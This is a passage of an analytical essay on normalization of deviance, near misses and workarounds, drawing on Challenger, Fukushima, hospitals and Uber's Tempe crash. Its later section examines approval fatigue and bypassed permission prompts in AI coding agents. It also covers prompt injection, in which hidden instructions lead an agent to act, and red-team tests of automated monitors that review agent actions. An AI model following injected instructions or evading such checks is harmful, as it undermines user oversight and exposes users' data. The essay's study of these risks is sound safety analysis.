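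NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The 24 successful flights could not have been the cause of the managers' confidence. Someone who thought before the first launch that the two estimates were equally likely to be right should have given the managers' figure a probability of only 56 per cent after those flights. To show at the 95 per cent confidence level that the risk was below 1 in 100, NASA would have needed 299 flights without a loss. To show that it was below 1 in 100,000, it would have needed about 300,000 flights. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two, or about one in 68, which is close to the engineers' estimate.

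Other solid-fuel rockets had been flying for decades and provided a longer record. Feynman cited a safety officer's count of nearly 2,900 rocket flights, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. He thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature rockets, leaving out the early failures of new designs, and perhaps slightly better than 1 in 100 with special care. Each shuttle used two boosters, which roughly doubled the risk per flight.

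Counting successful flights also discards information, because a flight with a burnt seal counts the same as one with no damage. Feynman objected that officials even took the damage as reassurance. On one flight, hot gas had eroded an O-ring a third of a radius deep. Tests had shown that the ring would fail only if it was cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge on which a beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. The bridge's engineers didn't expect any crack, so the crack means the design is flawed, and the remaining two thirds of the beam are not a margin of safety.

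The calculation's weak point is its assumption that every flight carried the same risk. Challenger's joints were far colder at launch than those of any earlier flight, so even several hundred successful launches in warm weather would have been little evidence about the risk that morning. Twenty-four safe flights are still good evidence against a risk of one in five, which would have produced such a run less than once in 200 times, but they are very weak evidence that the risk is as low as one in a thousand. Barkett and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they call it logically invalid to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety.

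### Experiments with near misses

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study decisions at Georgetown University, have tested how people react when luck prevents a failure. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), they had students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rate a project manager whose decisions ended in a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and both ratings differed significantly from those after a failure.

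In a second set of studies, people chose between a safer and a riskier option, and those who had heard about earlier near misses were more inclined to take the risk. Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen described one of these experiments in the Harvard Business Review in April 2011. Participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and learned that a severe sandstorm was 95 per cent likely and would have a 40 per cent chance of wrecking the wheels if they drove on. About three quarters of those who knew that the rover had come through earlier storms chose to drive, compared with 13 per cent of those without that information.

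Both groups said they knew that the risk was 40 per cent, so the near misses do not seem to have changed their estimates. A careful participant could sensibly have lowered the figure, since a rover that keeps surviving storms may be tougher than its designers thought. Dillon and Tinsley likewise conclude that near misses make people feel safer without necessarily changing the probability they would give if asked. If so, telling NASA's managers the right number would not have been enough.

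Experts who had experienced a near miss also took fewer precautions in a later study, *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011). The participants included members of the public and specialists in risk and natural disasters. According to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, people in both groups who had experienced a near miss chose less flood insurance than people who had not, with some choosing none, and were less willing to evacuate.

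The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, distinguishes "resilient" near misses, which look like disasters that people avoided, from "vulnerable" ones, which look like disasters that almost happened. If a tree happens to stop a mudslide just short of a house, the owner can conclude that the house is in a safe spot or that only the tree saved it. Owners who draw the first conclusion take more risks, while those who draw the second are more likely to take precautions. Dillon thinks the interpretation changes how dangerous the event seems, but not how likely it seems.

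*Time-Varying Risk Aversion* (Shum and Xin, 2022) used detailed driving data from a mobile phone app and found that people drove more cautiously after a near-miss accident. In its preferred estimate, motorway driving fell by about 43 per cent. This contradicts AIHA's trade article *Interpreting near misses*, which calls the research "unequivocal" that people are much more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming. A likely reason is that a driver who has just missed another car feels the danger directly. NASA's engineers, by contrast, found soot on an O-ring when they took the booster apart after a successful flight, and a worker who reaches past an open guard without touching the cutter may not notice a near miss at all.

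Organizations can influence which lesson people draw. According to Design World, a study of NASA co-authored by Madsen found that people recognized more near misses when they thought the project was important and when their leaders stressed safety over goals such as efficiency.

These experiments support one step of the theory well. The researchers decided who would hear about a near miss, so that information probably caused the difference between the groups. But participants made mostly hypothetical choices in one sitting, so the studies did not test how people behave over years under a production target as standards gradually slip.

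Dillon, Madsen and two colleagues charted the anomalies that NASA reported on shuttle missions. According to Sedlar and colleagues, the chart showed many more reports from early missions than from those shortly before each disaster. Dillon's team thought that people had stopped reporting familiar problems. Reports could also have fallen because engineers had fixed the faults, but foam kept coming off the tank, and NASA still downgraded that problem from an "in-flight anomaly" to an "action item" a few months before Columbia was lost.

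### The organizations that drifted and had no accident

Most of the evidence for the whole chain from a first harmless deviation to a disaster comes from investigations of disasters. In a 2011 article quoted in Mistake Bank's *Ignoring near misses can lead to catastrophe* (2011), Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen wrote that several near misses preceded every disaster and business crisis they studied. But this would also be true if every company had several near misses a year and only a few ever had a disaster.

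Suppose 600 of 1,000 factories have drifted a long way from their written procedures, and ten of the 1,000 have a serious accident. If six of those ten had drifted, drift makes no difference, because 60% of all the factories had drifted. If all ten had drifted, drift matters a great deal, even though 590 of the 600 factories that drifted had no accident. Investigators can't judge whether drift makes accidents more likely without knowing how common it is in factories that nobody investigates. Surveys of defeated safeguards suggest that it is very common.

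Barkett and colleagues say their three cases, Challenger, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX, establish how normalization of deviance works but not how often it ends in failure. They chose these cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly. Vaughan's study of Challenger has the same limit. It explains in detail how one organization came to accept one fault, but NASA and its contractors also accepted risks in many other shuttle parts that never destroyed a shuttle.

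A separate problem is hindsight, which makes an outcome seem more likely once it is known. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and told some of them how it had ended. He then asked everyone how likely the various outcomes had been, given only the facts in the account. People who had been told that a particular outcome occurred rated it as more likely than people who had not, even when they tried to ignore what they knew. An accident investigator also knows the outcome, and so notices the memo that predicted the disaster but overlooks the hundreds that predicted disasters that never happened.

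Rasmussen argued that people practically never follow rules to the letter, even in nuclear plants, because whoever writes a rule usually has one task in mind and the worker has several to do at once. Civil servants can hold a strike by obeying all their instructions. After an accident, it is therefore easy to find someone who broke a formal rule by following established practice. Rasmussen thought this helped to explain why reviews blamed human error so often, in 70 to 80 per cent of cases.

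If everyone breaks rules all the time, "deviance" may just be a name for ordinary adjustments that happened to come before an accident. This objection is serious, but it applies to some cases more than others. The shuttle's design did not allow for burnt O-rings or falling foam, so anyone could have called them deviations at the time. The Chernobyl crew's decision to run the test at 200 megawatts is much harder to call a deviation, because no rule forbade it.

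### How strong is the research as a whole?

Sedlar and colleagues reviewed how researchers had applied normalization of deviance to high-risk industries. They searched four databases in February 2021, found 147 papers and kept 33. They left out papers that discussed only the shuttle disasters. Of the 33 papers, 14 were about healthcare, nine about energy and the process industries, and ten about other fields or no particular industry.

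The same themes came up in most fields: production pressure, badly designed procedures, leadership, culture, a growing tolerance of risk, the lack of bad consequences, and weak responses to early warnings. Production pressure appeared in 11 of the 14 healthcare papers. Growing tolerance of risk appeared in eight of the nine papers on energy and process industries but only three of the healthcare papers, perhaps because medical staff are less willing to discuss it.

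Some of the examples are close to Rasmussen's model. Train drivers had gradually changed how they interpreted signals so that trains could move faster, and on some journeys they drove under continuous caution signals, which had lost much of their meaning. Anaesthetists sometimes disconnected a patient's monitors early to free the operating room. According to several papers, a new safety device can encourage shortcuts, because people assume it has solved the problem and drop older precautions. According to one paper on the oil and gas industry, shortcuts rarely cause serious trouble and often help the organization meet its targets, which the theory needs to explain why people keep taking them.

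The evidence behind these themes is thin, as Sedlar and colleagues make clear. Most of the 33 papers they reviewed are conceptual or rely on case studies and accident reports. Twenty-one used secondary data, and seven of the remaining "13" were case studies (21 and 13 add up to 34, so one of the counts must be wrong). One person did all the coding. The team did not grade the quality of the studies, because the usual methods do not suit conceptual papers, and it describes its own model as preliminary and untested. Its table of the papers lists interviews, observations, legal claims and incident reports, but no study that measured drift in many organizations and then tracked which ones had accidents.

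Barkett and colleagues go further, citing the review as consistent evidence of the process in every sector examined. They infer that the process is part of the structure of organizations that manage risk under competitive pressure. The review does not support that inference, because Sedlar's team searched for the phrases "normalization of deviance" and "risk normalization" and discarded papers that discussed neither idea. They were therefore bound to find the process in every sector they covered.

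## Do workarounds also keep systems safe?

Rasmussen argued that people hardly ever follow rules to the letter. If he was right, and most days still end without an accident, these departures from the rules may be part of the reason. They may even prevent more accidents than they cause. A system without goals tries neither to escape its containment nor to stay inside it.

### Work as imagined and work as done

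The best-known version of this argument comes from the Danish safety researcher Erik Hollnagel. He and two colleagues from health care distinguish work as imagined from work as done. Work as imagined is the job as managers, designers and rule-writers picture it under normal conditions. Work as done is what people do with the staff, time and equipment they have that day.

Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015), in *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, call the traditional approach Safety-I, which defines safety as having as few things as possible go wrong. It assumes that accidents happen because some part, mechanical or human, has failed. Managers look for the failed part, repair it or add a barrier, and try to make work as done match work as imagined. Safety-II defines safety as having as many things as possible go right, so it also involves studying ordinary days.

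The argument for Safety-II starts from the claim that nobody can fully describe a workplace as complicated as an emergency department. Written instructions therefore always leave gaps, which people fill by adjusting what they do. They are short of time and information, so their adjustments are approximate. These are usually good enough, but occasionally several combine badly. The same adjustments therefore produce both successes and failures. If a task fails once in 10,000 attempts, investigators study the one failure and ignore the 9,999 successes, in which people probably did much the same thing.

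This is a good objection to anyone who finds a shortcut behind an accident and concludes that it was the problem. Suppose nurses on an understaffed ward give 100,000 doses a year, take a shortcut with every one, and 20 patients come to harm. Investigators will find a shortcut in all 20 cases. The shortcut prevents 80 injuries a year if the full procedure would have delayed so many doses that 100 patients came to harm, but it causes 15 if the full procedure would have harmed only five. The 20 case reports would look the same either way, so they aren't evidence that the shortcut is dangerous. Hollnagel's argument doesn't establish that it is safe, either.

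Hollnagel and colleagues go too far when they write that safety "cannot be managed by imposing constraints on normal work". The interlocks on the Therac-20 were such constraints, and they protected patients from a software error that nobody knew about. But Hollnagel and colleagues concede that the need for adjustment is small in well-engineered fields such as aviation and manufacturing, that most adverse events are still simple enough for the old methods, and that many bad outcomes come from accumulated shortcuts combined with poor supervision. They want Safety-II to supplement Safety-I rather than replace it.

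### Working to rule

The work-to-rule, a tactic in labour disputes, is evidence that written rules alone do not keep a system running. Employees do no more than their rules require and strictly follow time-consuming rules that nobody normally enforces. Managers can hardly discipline them for obeying, yet the work slows down, which would not happen if the rules fully described the job.

Hollnagel and colleagues describe what the same thing would mean in a hospital. Guidelines for a common complaint such as headache or asthma can run to 50 pages or more, and doctors who read and applied them all for every patient would have almost no time to treat anyone. Some public health systems have more than 2,000 policies technically in force, and enforcing all of them all the time would shut the system down.

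A work-to-rule is weaker evidence about safety than about output. Trains that run late because drivers are making every check may be safer than trains that run on time. The employees are also trying to cause disruption, so they will choose the most obstructive reading of each rule. The argument that workarounds keep systems safe is strongest where delay itself does harm. An emergency department, for example, usually can't postpone its patients the way an airline can cancel a flight in bad weather.

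### Seawater at Fukushima

After the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011, the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan lost power and, with it, every method of injecting water that its operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared for an emergency. Workers connected fire engines to an outside inlet meant for fire-fighting water and used them to pump water towards the Unit 1 reactor. The purpose of this workaround was to contain the hazard.

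The plant manager, Masao Yoshida, planned to switch to seawater when the fresh water ran low, and TEPCO's president approved. An explosion at 15:36 on 12 March wrecked the hoses. According to TEPCO's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station Unit Seawater Injection Timeline and Discontinuance*, word reached the plant at about 18:05 that the industry minister had ordered the use of seawater, and pumping began at 19:04. At 19:25 TEPCO's liaison at the Prime Minister's Office reported that the office had not yet approved the injection.

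The Prime Minister, Naoto Kan, wanted assurance that seawater would not restart the nuclear chain reaction. TEPCO says its head office expected only a short pause, feared damaging its cooperation with the government, and decided to suspend pumping after consulting the plant. Yoshida thought that continuing was more important than anything else, and he kept the pumps running. Sources quoted in The Japan Times' *Disregard Tepco order, boss told plant workers* (2011) say that before he gave the order to stop, he told his workers to disregard it.

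In late May TEPCO announced that pumping had stopped for nearly an hour, but it withdrew this five days later (The Japan Times, *Tepco now says reactor seawater injection wasn't halted*, 2011). The media had already reported that Kan ordered the halt and suggested that the halt might have made the accident worse. Kan denied ordering it. People had spent days arguing over the effects of a halt that never happened, because Yoshida had hidden the fact that he kept pumping.

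*Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies*, a chapter of the government inquiry's final report published by Japan's Cabinet Secretariat, finds that Yoshida had usually already decided to do what the Prime Minister's Office advised. On several occasions they disagreed, and the advice influenced what happened at the plant because head office and Yoshida gave it weight. The chapter counts the seawater injection at Unit 1 among these occasions, though its description fits head office much better than Yoshida that evening.

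His disobedience probably did little for the reactor. TEPCO's *Evaluation into the amounts of water injected to Unit 1* estimates that the fire engines were delivering 32.4 cubic metres an hour at the time, of which 10.8 reached the reactor vessel. The rest ran off through side branches, mostly towards the condenser, because the pipes normally supplied other equipment. Even the 10.8 may be too high, because the estimate assumes a higher pump pressure than some of the recorded readings. TEPCO also thought that, in a later spell of pumping, no water may have been arriving by the time the engines stopped. Its earlier modelling suggested that the vessel had ruptured before anyone began pumping. An hour's pause would therefore have deprived the reactor of at most about 11 cubic metres of water, and later that evening the engines stopped for two hours anyway.

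Yoshida's decision still looks right given what he knew. Nobody at the plant could see a technical benefit to pausing, and an overheating reactor needs water. He disobeyed an instruction but stayed within the emergency plan, which gave the plant manager authority over emergency measures. TEPCO concluded that it needed to re-examine the chain of command and that head office should support the plant manager without interfering. The case supports giving discretion to the person on site more than it supports ignoring rules.

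### Discretion on the flight deck

In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organizations that did dangerous work for long periods with very few accidents, which they called high-reliability organizations. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) uses flight operations on American aircraft carriers as its example, where crews launch and land jets on a short, crowded deck.

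Rochlin and colleagues were surprised by how flexibly the aircraft carrier ran. They had expected a constant series of orders and salutes. Trouble on deck can develop too quickly for anyone to consult the chain of command, so even the most junior sailor has the authority, and the duty, to stop flight operations. Superiors may review the decision later, but they don't punish a sailor for being wrong.

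La Porte and Paula Consolini found a similar pattern in air traffic control. In quiet periods, controllers worked within an ordinary hierarchy. When traffic grew heavy, colleagues gathered round the busiest controller to watch for conflicts between aircraft and offer help, and skill mattered more than rank. Controllers had also rehearsed a third set of roles for emergencies.

These organizations have several ways to keep discretion from turning into drift. Sailors on deck mainly have the freedom to stop work, so misusing it causes delay but seldom deaths. Other people are watching and can object at once. Crews also change constantly, and Rochlin and colleagues thought that the endless retraining protected the ship from the complacency of a stable routine. The organizational psychologist Karl Weick, who worked with Roberts, later stressed a preoccupation with failure, which means treating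 a small lapse as a sign that something may be wrong with the whole system. NASA's managers did the opposite when they treated a partly burnt O-ring as evidence of a safety margin.

This kind of reliability can disappear quickly. APSF (2003), an anaesthesia safety foundation, cites the American submarine Greeneville, which hit a Japanese fishing boat in 2001. Job descriptions required the sonar operator and another technician to question their commander's actions, but neither did so. According to the foundation, the culture on board went from high to low reliability within hours.

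The research has a selection problem that mirrors the one in accident studies. The Berkeley group chose organizations with good records, so it could not tell which of their habits also occur in organizations with bad records. *Organizing for Reliability* adds that the original work studied parts of organizations, such as flight operations, that did not necessarily represent the whole.

### Sagan's close calls

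A good safety record can also hide close calls. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested two theories against the history of the American nuclear arsenal, which had never had an accidental detonation or launch. The high-reliability view, in a passage quoted in UNIDIR's *A Limit to Safety* (2023), holds that good design and management can make even extremely hazardous technology extremely safe, while Perrow's theory holds that serious accidents are inevitable. Sagan searched formerly classified archives and found what Princeton University Press calls "a hidden history of frightening 'close calls'".

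During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the takeoff signal instead, and pilots headed for the runway in nuclear-armed interceptors. An officer drove out and flashed his lights to stop them.

Some of the danger came from workarounds. In the same week, crews at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana hurried their first Minuteman missiles into service without the usual checks. They kept the launch codes and the equipment for enabling a launch together at the site, although the rules required separate storage, so people there could physically have launched a missile on their own. Safeguards could also create danger. In 1968 a bomber carrying nuclear weapons crashed near the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland.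 The bomber had been patrolling there so its crew could tell commanders whether an attack had destroyed the radar if they lost contact with it. A crash into the radar could have looked like an attack.

Sagan's cases are strong evidence against the idea that a clean record proves an organization safe. They are weaker evidence against Hollnagel's argument, because at Volk Field the formal system sent the aircraft out and one person's improvisation stopped them. But the safety of nuclear weapons should not depend on an officer reaching his car in time. Sagan also doubted that the military learned much from such events, since units that had nearly caused a disaster had good reasons to keep quiet about the event or describe it as a success.

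### The quick fix that hides the cause

Nurses have the same problem on a smaller scale, usually without meaning to hide anything. Tucker and Edmondson (2003), in *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, studied what nurses do when something they need is missing or broken. According to Psych Safety's summary of the same title, the researchers observed 26 nurses for 239 hours at nine hospitals, eight of them chosen for a reputation for excellent nursing. They recorded 194 failures in the hospitals' processes. About 86 per cent were problems such as missing supplies, broken equipment or wrong information, and the rest were errors.

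Nurses nearly always solved the immediate problem and moved on, which Tucker and Edmondson call first-order problem solving. A nurse who finds no clean sheets, for example, takes some from the next ward. The patient gets a clean bed, but the laundry staff don't learn that they delivered too few, and the next ward is short. In second-order problem solving, the nurse would also deal with the cause, or at least tell someone who could.

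ECRI's *Reporting and second-order problem solving can turn short-term fixes into long-term remedies* puts the share of quick fixes at 93 per cent. PSQH's *Turn Short-Term Fixes Into Long-Term Remedies* says that the other 7 per cent mostly just told somebody about the problem, and that in only one instance did anyone change the system to stop it from recurring. (Both articles describe these as percentages of nurses. If they refer to the same 26 people, they are more likely percentages of problems, since no whole number of nurses out of 26 rounds to 93 per cent.)

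Tucker told the Harvard Gazette (2002) that the most experienced nurses were the best at quick fixes and took satisfaction in them. The nurses were not careless, but they had little time left after caring for their patients, and "there's no organizational mechanism to learn from these individual failures". According to ECRI, nurses who reported small failures also risked being seen as complainers.

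Without the fixes, patients would have waited for sheets, drugs and equipment, so Hollnagel is right that the hospital depended on the fixes. But each fix also removed evidence of the supply problem, so managers who saw only the results would conclude that the supply system worked.

Making workarounds harder, so that people have to report the problem, seems unwise unless somebody is available to fix it. Later experiments tried this with simulated hospital tasks, in which participants could get round a shortage with workarounds that complied with policy or with risky ones that did not. When workarounds were difficult, participants offered more ideas for improvement but were less likely to use compliant workarounds. In a second experiment with difficult workarounds, participants used compliant ones more if they could easily reach the person responsible for the process.

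### Telling a protective adjustment from a dangerous one

These cases suggest three questions about any departure from the rules: did people report it, could they undo it, and did anyone review it? The table applies these questions to cases from this section and earlier ones.

| Adjustment | Did people report it? | Could they undo it? | Who reviewed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sailor stops flights on a carrier | At once | Yes; flights can resume | Superiors, afterwards |
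| Yoshida keeps the seawater running | TEPCO disclosed it nearly eleven weeks later | They could stop the pumps, but not take the salt back out | TEPCO and the government inquiry, later |
| A nurse borrows sheets from another ward | Rarely | Yes | Usually nobody |
| A machine operator leaves a spare actuator in the interlock | Often not, though superiors often knew | Yes, but in most of the German cases nobody did | An inspector who happened to find it |
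| Mulloy waives the launch constraint on the O-rings | On paper, but officials one level up did not know | Until launch | Managers who also had flights to launch |

The questions work best for habits. Yoshida does badly on the question about reporting, but he made a single decision in an emergency, and he could have told head office the next day. When people make the same adjustment every week, the rule or the equipment no longer fits the work, and somebody should change one or the other. Reporting also matters because the person taking a shortcut usually can't see which other defences have gone.

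The O-ring waivers look better than they should because managers recorded them and could withdraw them until launch. But they lacked a reviewer with no stake in the schedule. Thiokol's engineers also had to prove their case to stop the launch, whereas a sailor on an aircraft carrier can stop operations without proving anything first. An adjustment that makes it easier to continue therefore needs stricter review than one that makes it easier to stop.

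Two workarounds for the same barrier can differ greatly in whether they help keep a system safe. When nurses override the barcode system because labels won't scan, the hospital learns from the log entries that its labels are bad, but it learns nothing when they scan a copied wristband instead.

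## Do users of AI systems work around the safeguards?

The company behind an AI coding agent can often see when users approve, refuse or switch off a safeguard, whereas a nurse who scans a copied wristband leaves no trace of the shortcut. A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to edit a software project's files and run commands to finish a task the user has described. Some commands can delete data or send it to strangers, so Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, originally prompted the user for approval by default before it changed a file or ran a command. The user could approve the action, refuse it, stop the prompts for that type of action, or turn off all prompts with a setting called "dangerously skip permissions".

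### What a high approval rate means

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93 per cent of approval prompts. Its later article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent. The company blames approval fatigue, in which people who have clicked "approve" many times stop paying close attention. Gomes and McPeak make the same argument about Cursor, a competing product, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*.

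The approval rate alone can't show that users have stopped reading. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer, who refused only the dangerous commands, would approve 99.9 per cent of them all. That is higher than either of Anthropic's figures and close to the 100 per cent that someone who never looked would approve. Anthropic grants that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but notes that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval. So users do read some of what the agent shows them. But people can reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, whereas they have little reason to reject a command to run the project's tests.

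An experiment that Anthropic paid for provides better evidence. A research vendor gave 1,053 professional testers coding work in a specially built environment, and partway through each session one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. About 17 per cent refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. That decline fits approval fatigue, but some of it could arise because testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but they had no data of their own to lose. Developers working on their own projects may refuse more often, but they would have to refuse several times as often for the prompts to offer much protection.

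Users also have a strong incentive to get rid of the prompts. Anthropic says developers face dozens or hundreds of them a day. At ten seconds each, 200 prompts would take more than half an hour. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses the prompts, and 62 per cent of users have at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do nearly anything on a computer.

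Some users probably don't realize how much they have allowed. By June 2026, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover every program in a language such as Python. A user who writes one may only want the agent to run tests without asking, but a Python program can delete or upload files as easily as a direct command.

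Using any of these ways round the prompts breaks no rule, because they are all features of the product, as the "proceed" key was on the Therac-25. The maker also expects users to rely on them more as they gain experience. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic attributes the rise in automatic approval to a gradual build-up of trust, but adds that some users may just be setting up the product to suit themselves.

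The two trends together suggest that experienced users stop checking each step and instead watch the work as a whole, stepping in when it goes wrong. This can be sensible when an agent is editing files, because the user can restore the old version. It works much less well when a command can wipe a database before the user has time to step in.

### Reading safety from a lack of attacks

In late 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's term, normalization of deviance, to companies that let AI agents act on text from outside sources. The main danger is prompt injection. An attacker hides instructions in a web page or file, and an agent that reads it follows them as if they came from the user. Rehberger argued that language models do not follow instructions reliably, especially when an attacker is involved, but that companies let the models' output trigger important actions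 anyway. This usually goes well, and he wrote that organizations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security", so they relax and may drop human oversight altogether.

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, the software developer Willison (2025) called the essay thought-provoking and said it addressed a long-standing worry. Prompt injection had not yet caused economic harm that made headlines, and Willison wondered whether anyone would care about it until it did.

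Rehberger is right that a year without attacks is weak evidence that the next will be safe. It is even weaker evidence than the space shuttle's successful launches were, because an attacker may well wait until agents have access to more bank accounts and company secrets, while cold weather is not timed to do harm. The comparison with NASA is also loose because NASA had a written specification that the burnt O-rings violated, whereas many companies that use agents never had a rule requiring a person to check each action. These companies may be taking a large risk without violating any standard of their own.

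Deliberate attacks give better evidence than waiting for incidents, because testers count the attempts. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injections ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models running in auto mode, in which a second AI system checks the agent's actions in place of the user. If the attempts were independent, this result would rule out a success rate above about 0.4 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. Ten attempts with the same injection are not really independent, and if each injection counts only once, the limit rises to about 4 per cent.

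The test shows little about how much the automated check contributed, because only 0.09 per cent of attacks succeeded when the same models ran without it, with permissions bypassed. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more useful. Attacks succeeded 19 per cent of the time when the model had full access and just under 6 per cent of the time with OpenAI's automated review. Anthropic had an interest in a comparison with a competitor, and OpenAI released a new version of its review system shortly before the article appeared.

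### The test car in Tempe

The supervisor of a self-driving test car also spends most of the time approving of what the machine does. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving system hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes the last seconds using the car's own data.

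Uber's system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then switched several times before settling on a bicycle. Whenever the classification changed, the system ignored her earlier positions, so it did not predict that she was walking into the car's path. Uber's designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

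The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and then held back the brakes for one second. The designers had added this delay because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After that second, the system could not avoid the collision within the braking limit Uber had set, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

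The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could confuse each other, and because the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo to decide which system should have priority, so the two could run together. Uber could presumably have done this before it put the cars on public roads.

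Instead, Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat, who was supposed to watch the road with hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The woman was in clear view from about 350 feet away. Based on the police estimate of the car's braking, an operator with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds could have stopped from 44 mph in about 170 feet, including about 70 feet of braking.

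Uber had also made it easier for an operator to stop watching. Until autumn 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record what the system did. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, added a tablet to simplify the recording, and told investigators that the change allowed it to increase the number of test vehicles. A camera filmed the operators, but managers seldom looked at the footage unless someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. They dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's footage before the crash.

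The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against automation complacency as contributing causes, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Automation complacency is the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. The operator had completed the route 73 times with the system driving, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. The board also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

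The disabled brakes fit the strong version of the claim about human search better than anything the Chernobyl crew switched off, because Uber had turned off a barrier that would probably have saved a life. But Uber did this for an engineering reason, and production pressure shows more clearly in its decision to remove the second operator. Uber had made the remaining operator one of the last barriers, yet hardly checked whether the operator was doing the job. The operator was not looking for a way past a barrier, and the driving system's own faults created the emergency, so the case as a whole still fits the moderate version.

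Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. Each car again had two operators. Uber monitored their attention in real time and kept Volvo's emergency braking on.

### Weights on the steering wheel

Some private drivers defeat this kind of supervision on purpose. Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. For years it checked this mainly by sensing the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. A weight attached to the wheel could imitate that force. In June 2018 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) told the seller of one such weight, the "Autopilot Buddy", to stop selling it. In April 2021 engineers at the magazine Consumer Reports hung a weighted chain on a Tesla's steering wheel, and the car drove round their test track with nobody in the driver's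 seat.

Tesla began using a camera inside the car to check drivers' attention in 2021. In December 2023 it recalled about two million cars in the United States, after NHTSA found that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update with more alerts and checks. When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it said foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes. It also opened an inquiry into the recall, because crashes had continued after the update. Drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

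"Misuse" here includes looking away, so the 13 crashes do not show how often drivers use weights. But the weights show that people will pay for a bypass even when no employer is pressing them to produce. Someone who bought the system to relax benefits a little each time it does not alert them. A camera makes the check harder to fool but does not remove that motive.

### A company that doubled its output

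*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company where production pressure was explicit. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before the author merges it into the product. The study analysed the records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

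| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. Longer working hours explained at most a fifth of the increase. The company now had 3.1 times as many pull requests and only 1.5 times as many reviewers. If the share that no human reviewed also rose from 11 to 32 per cent, roughly nine times as many pull requests a month had no human review.

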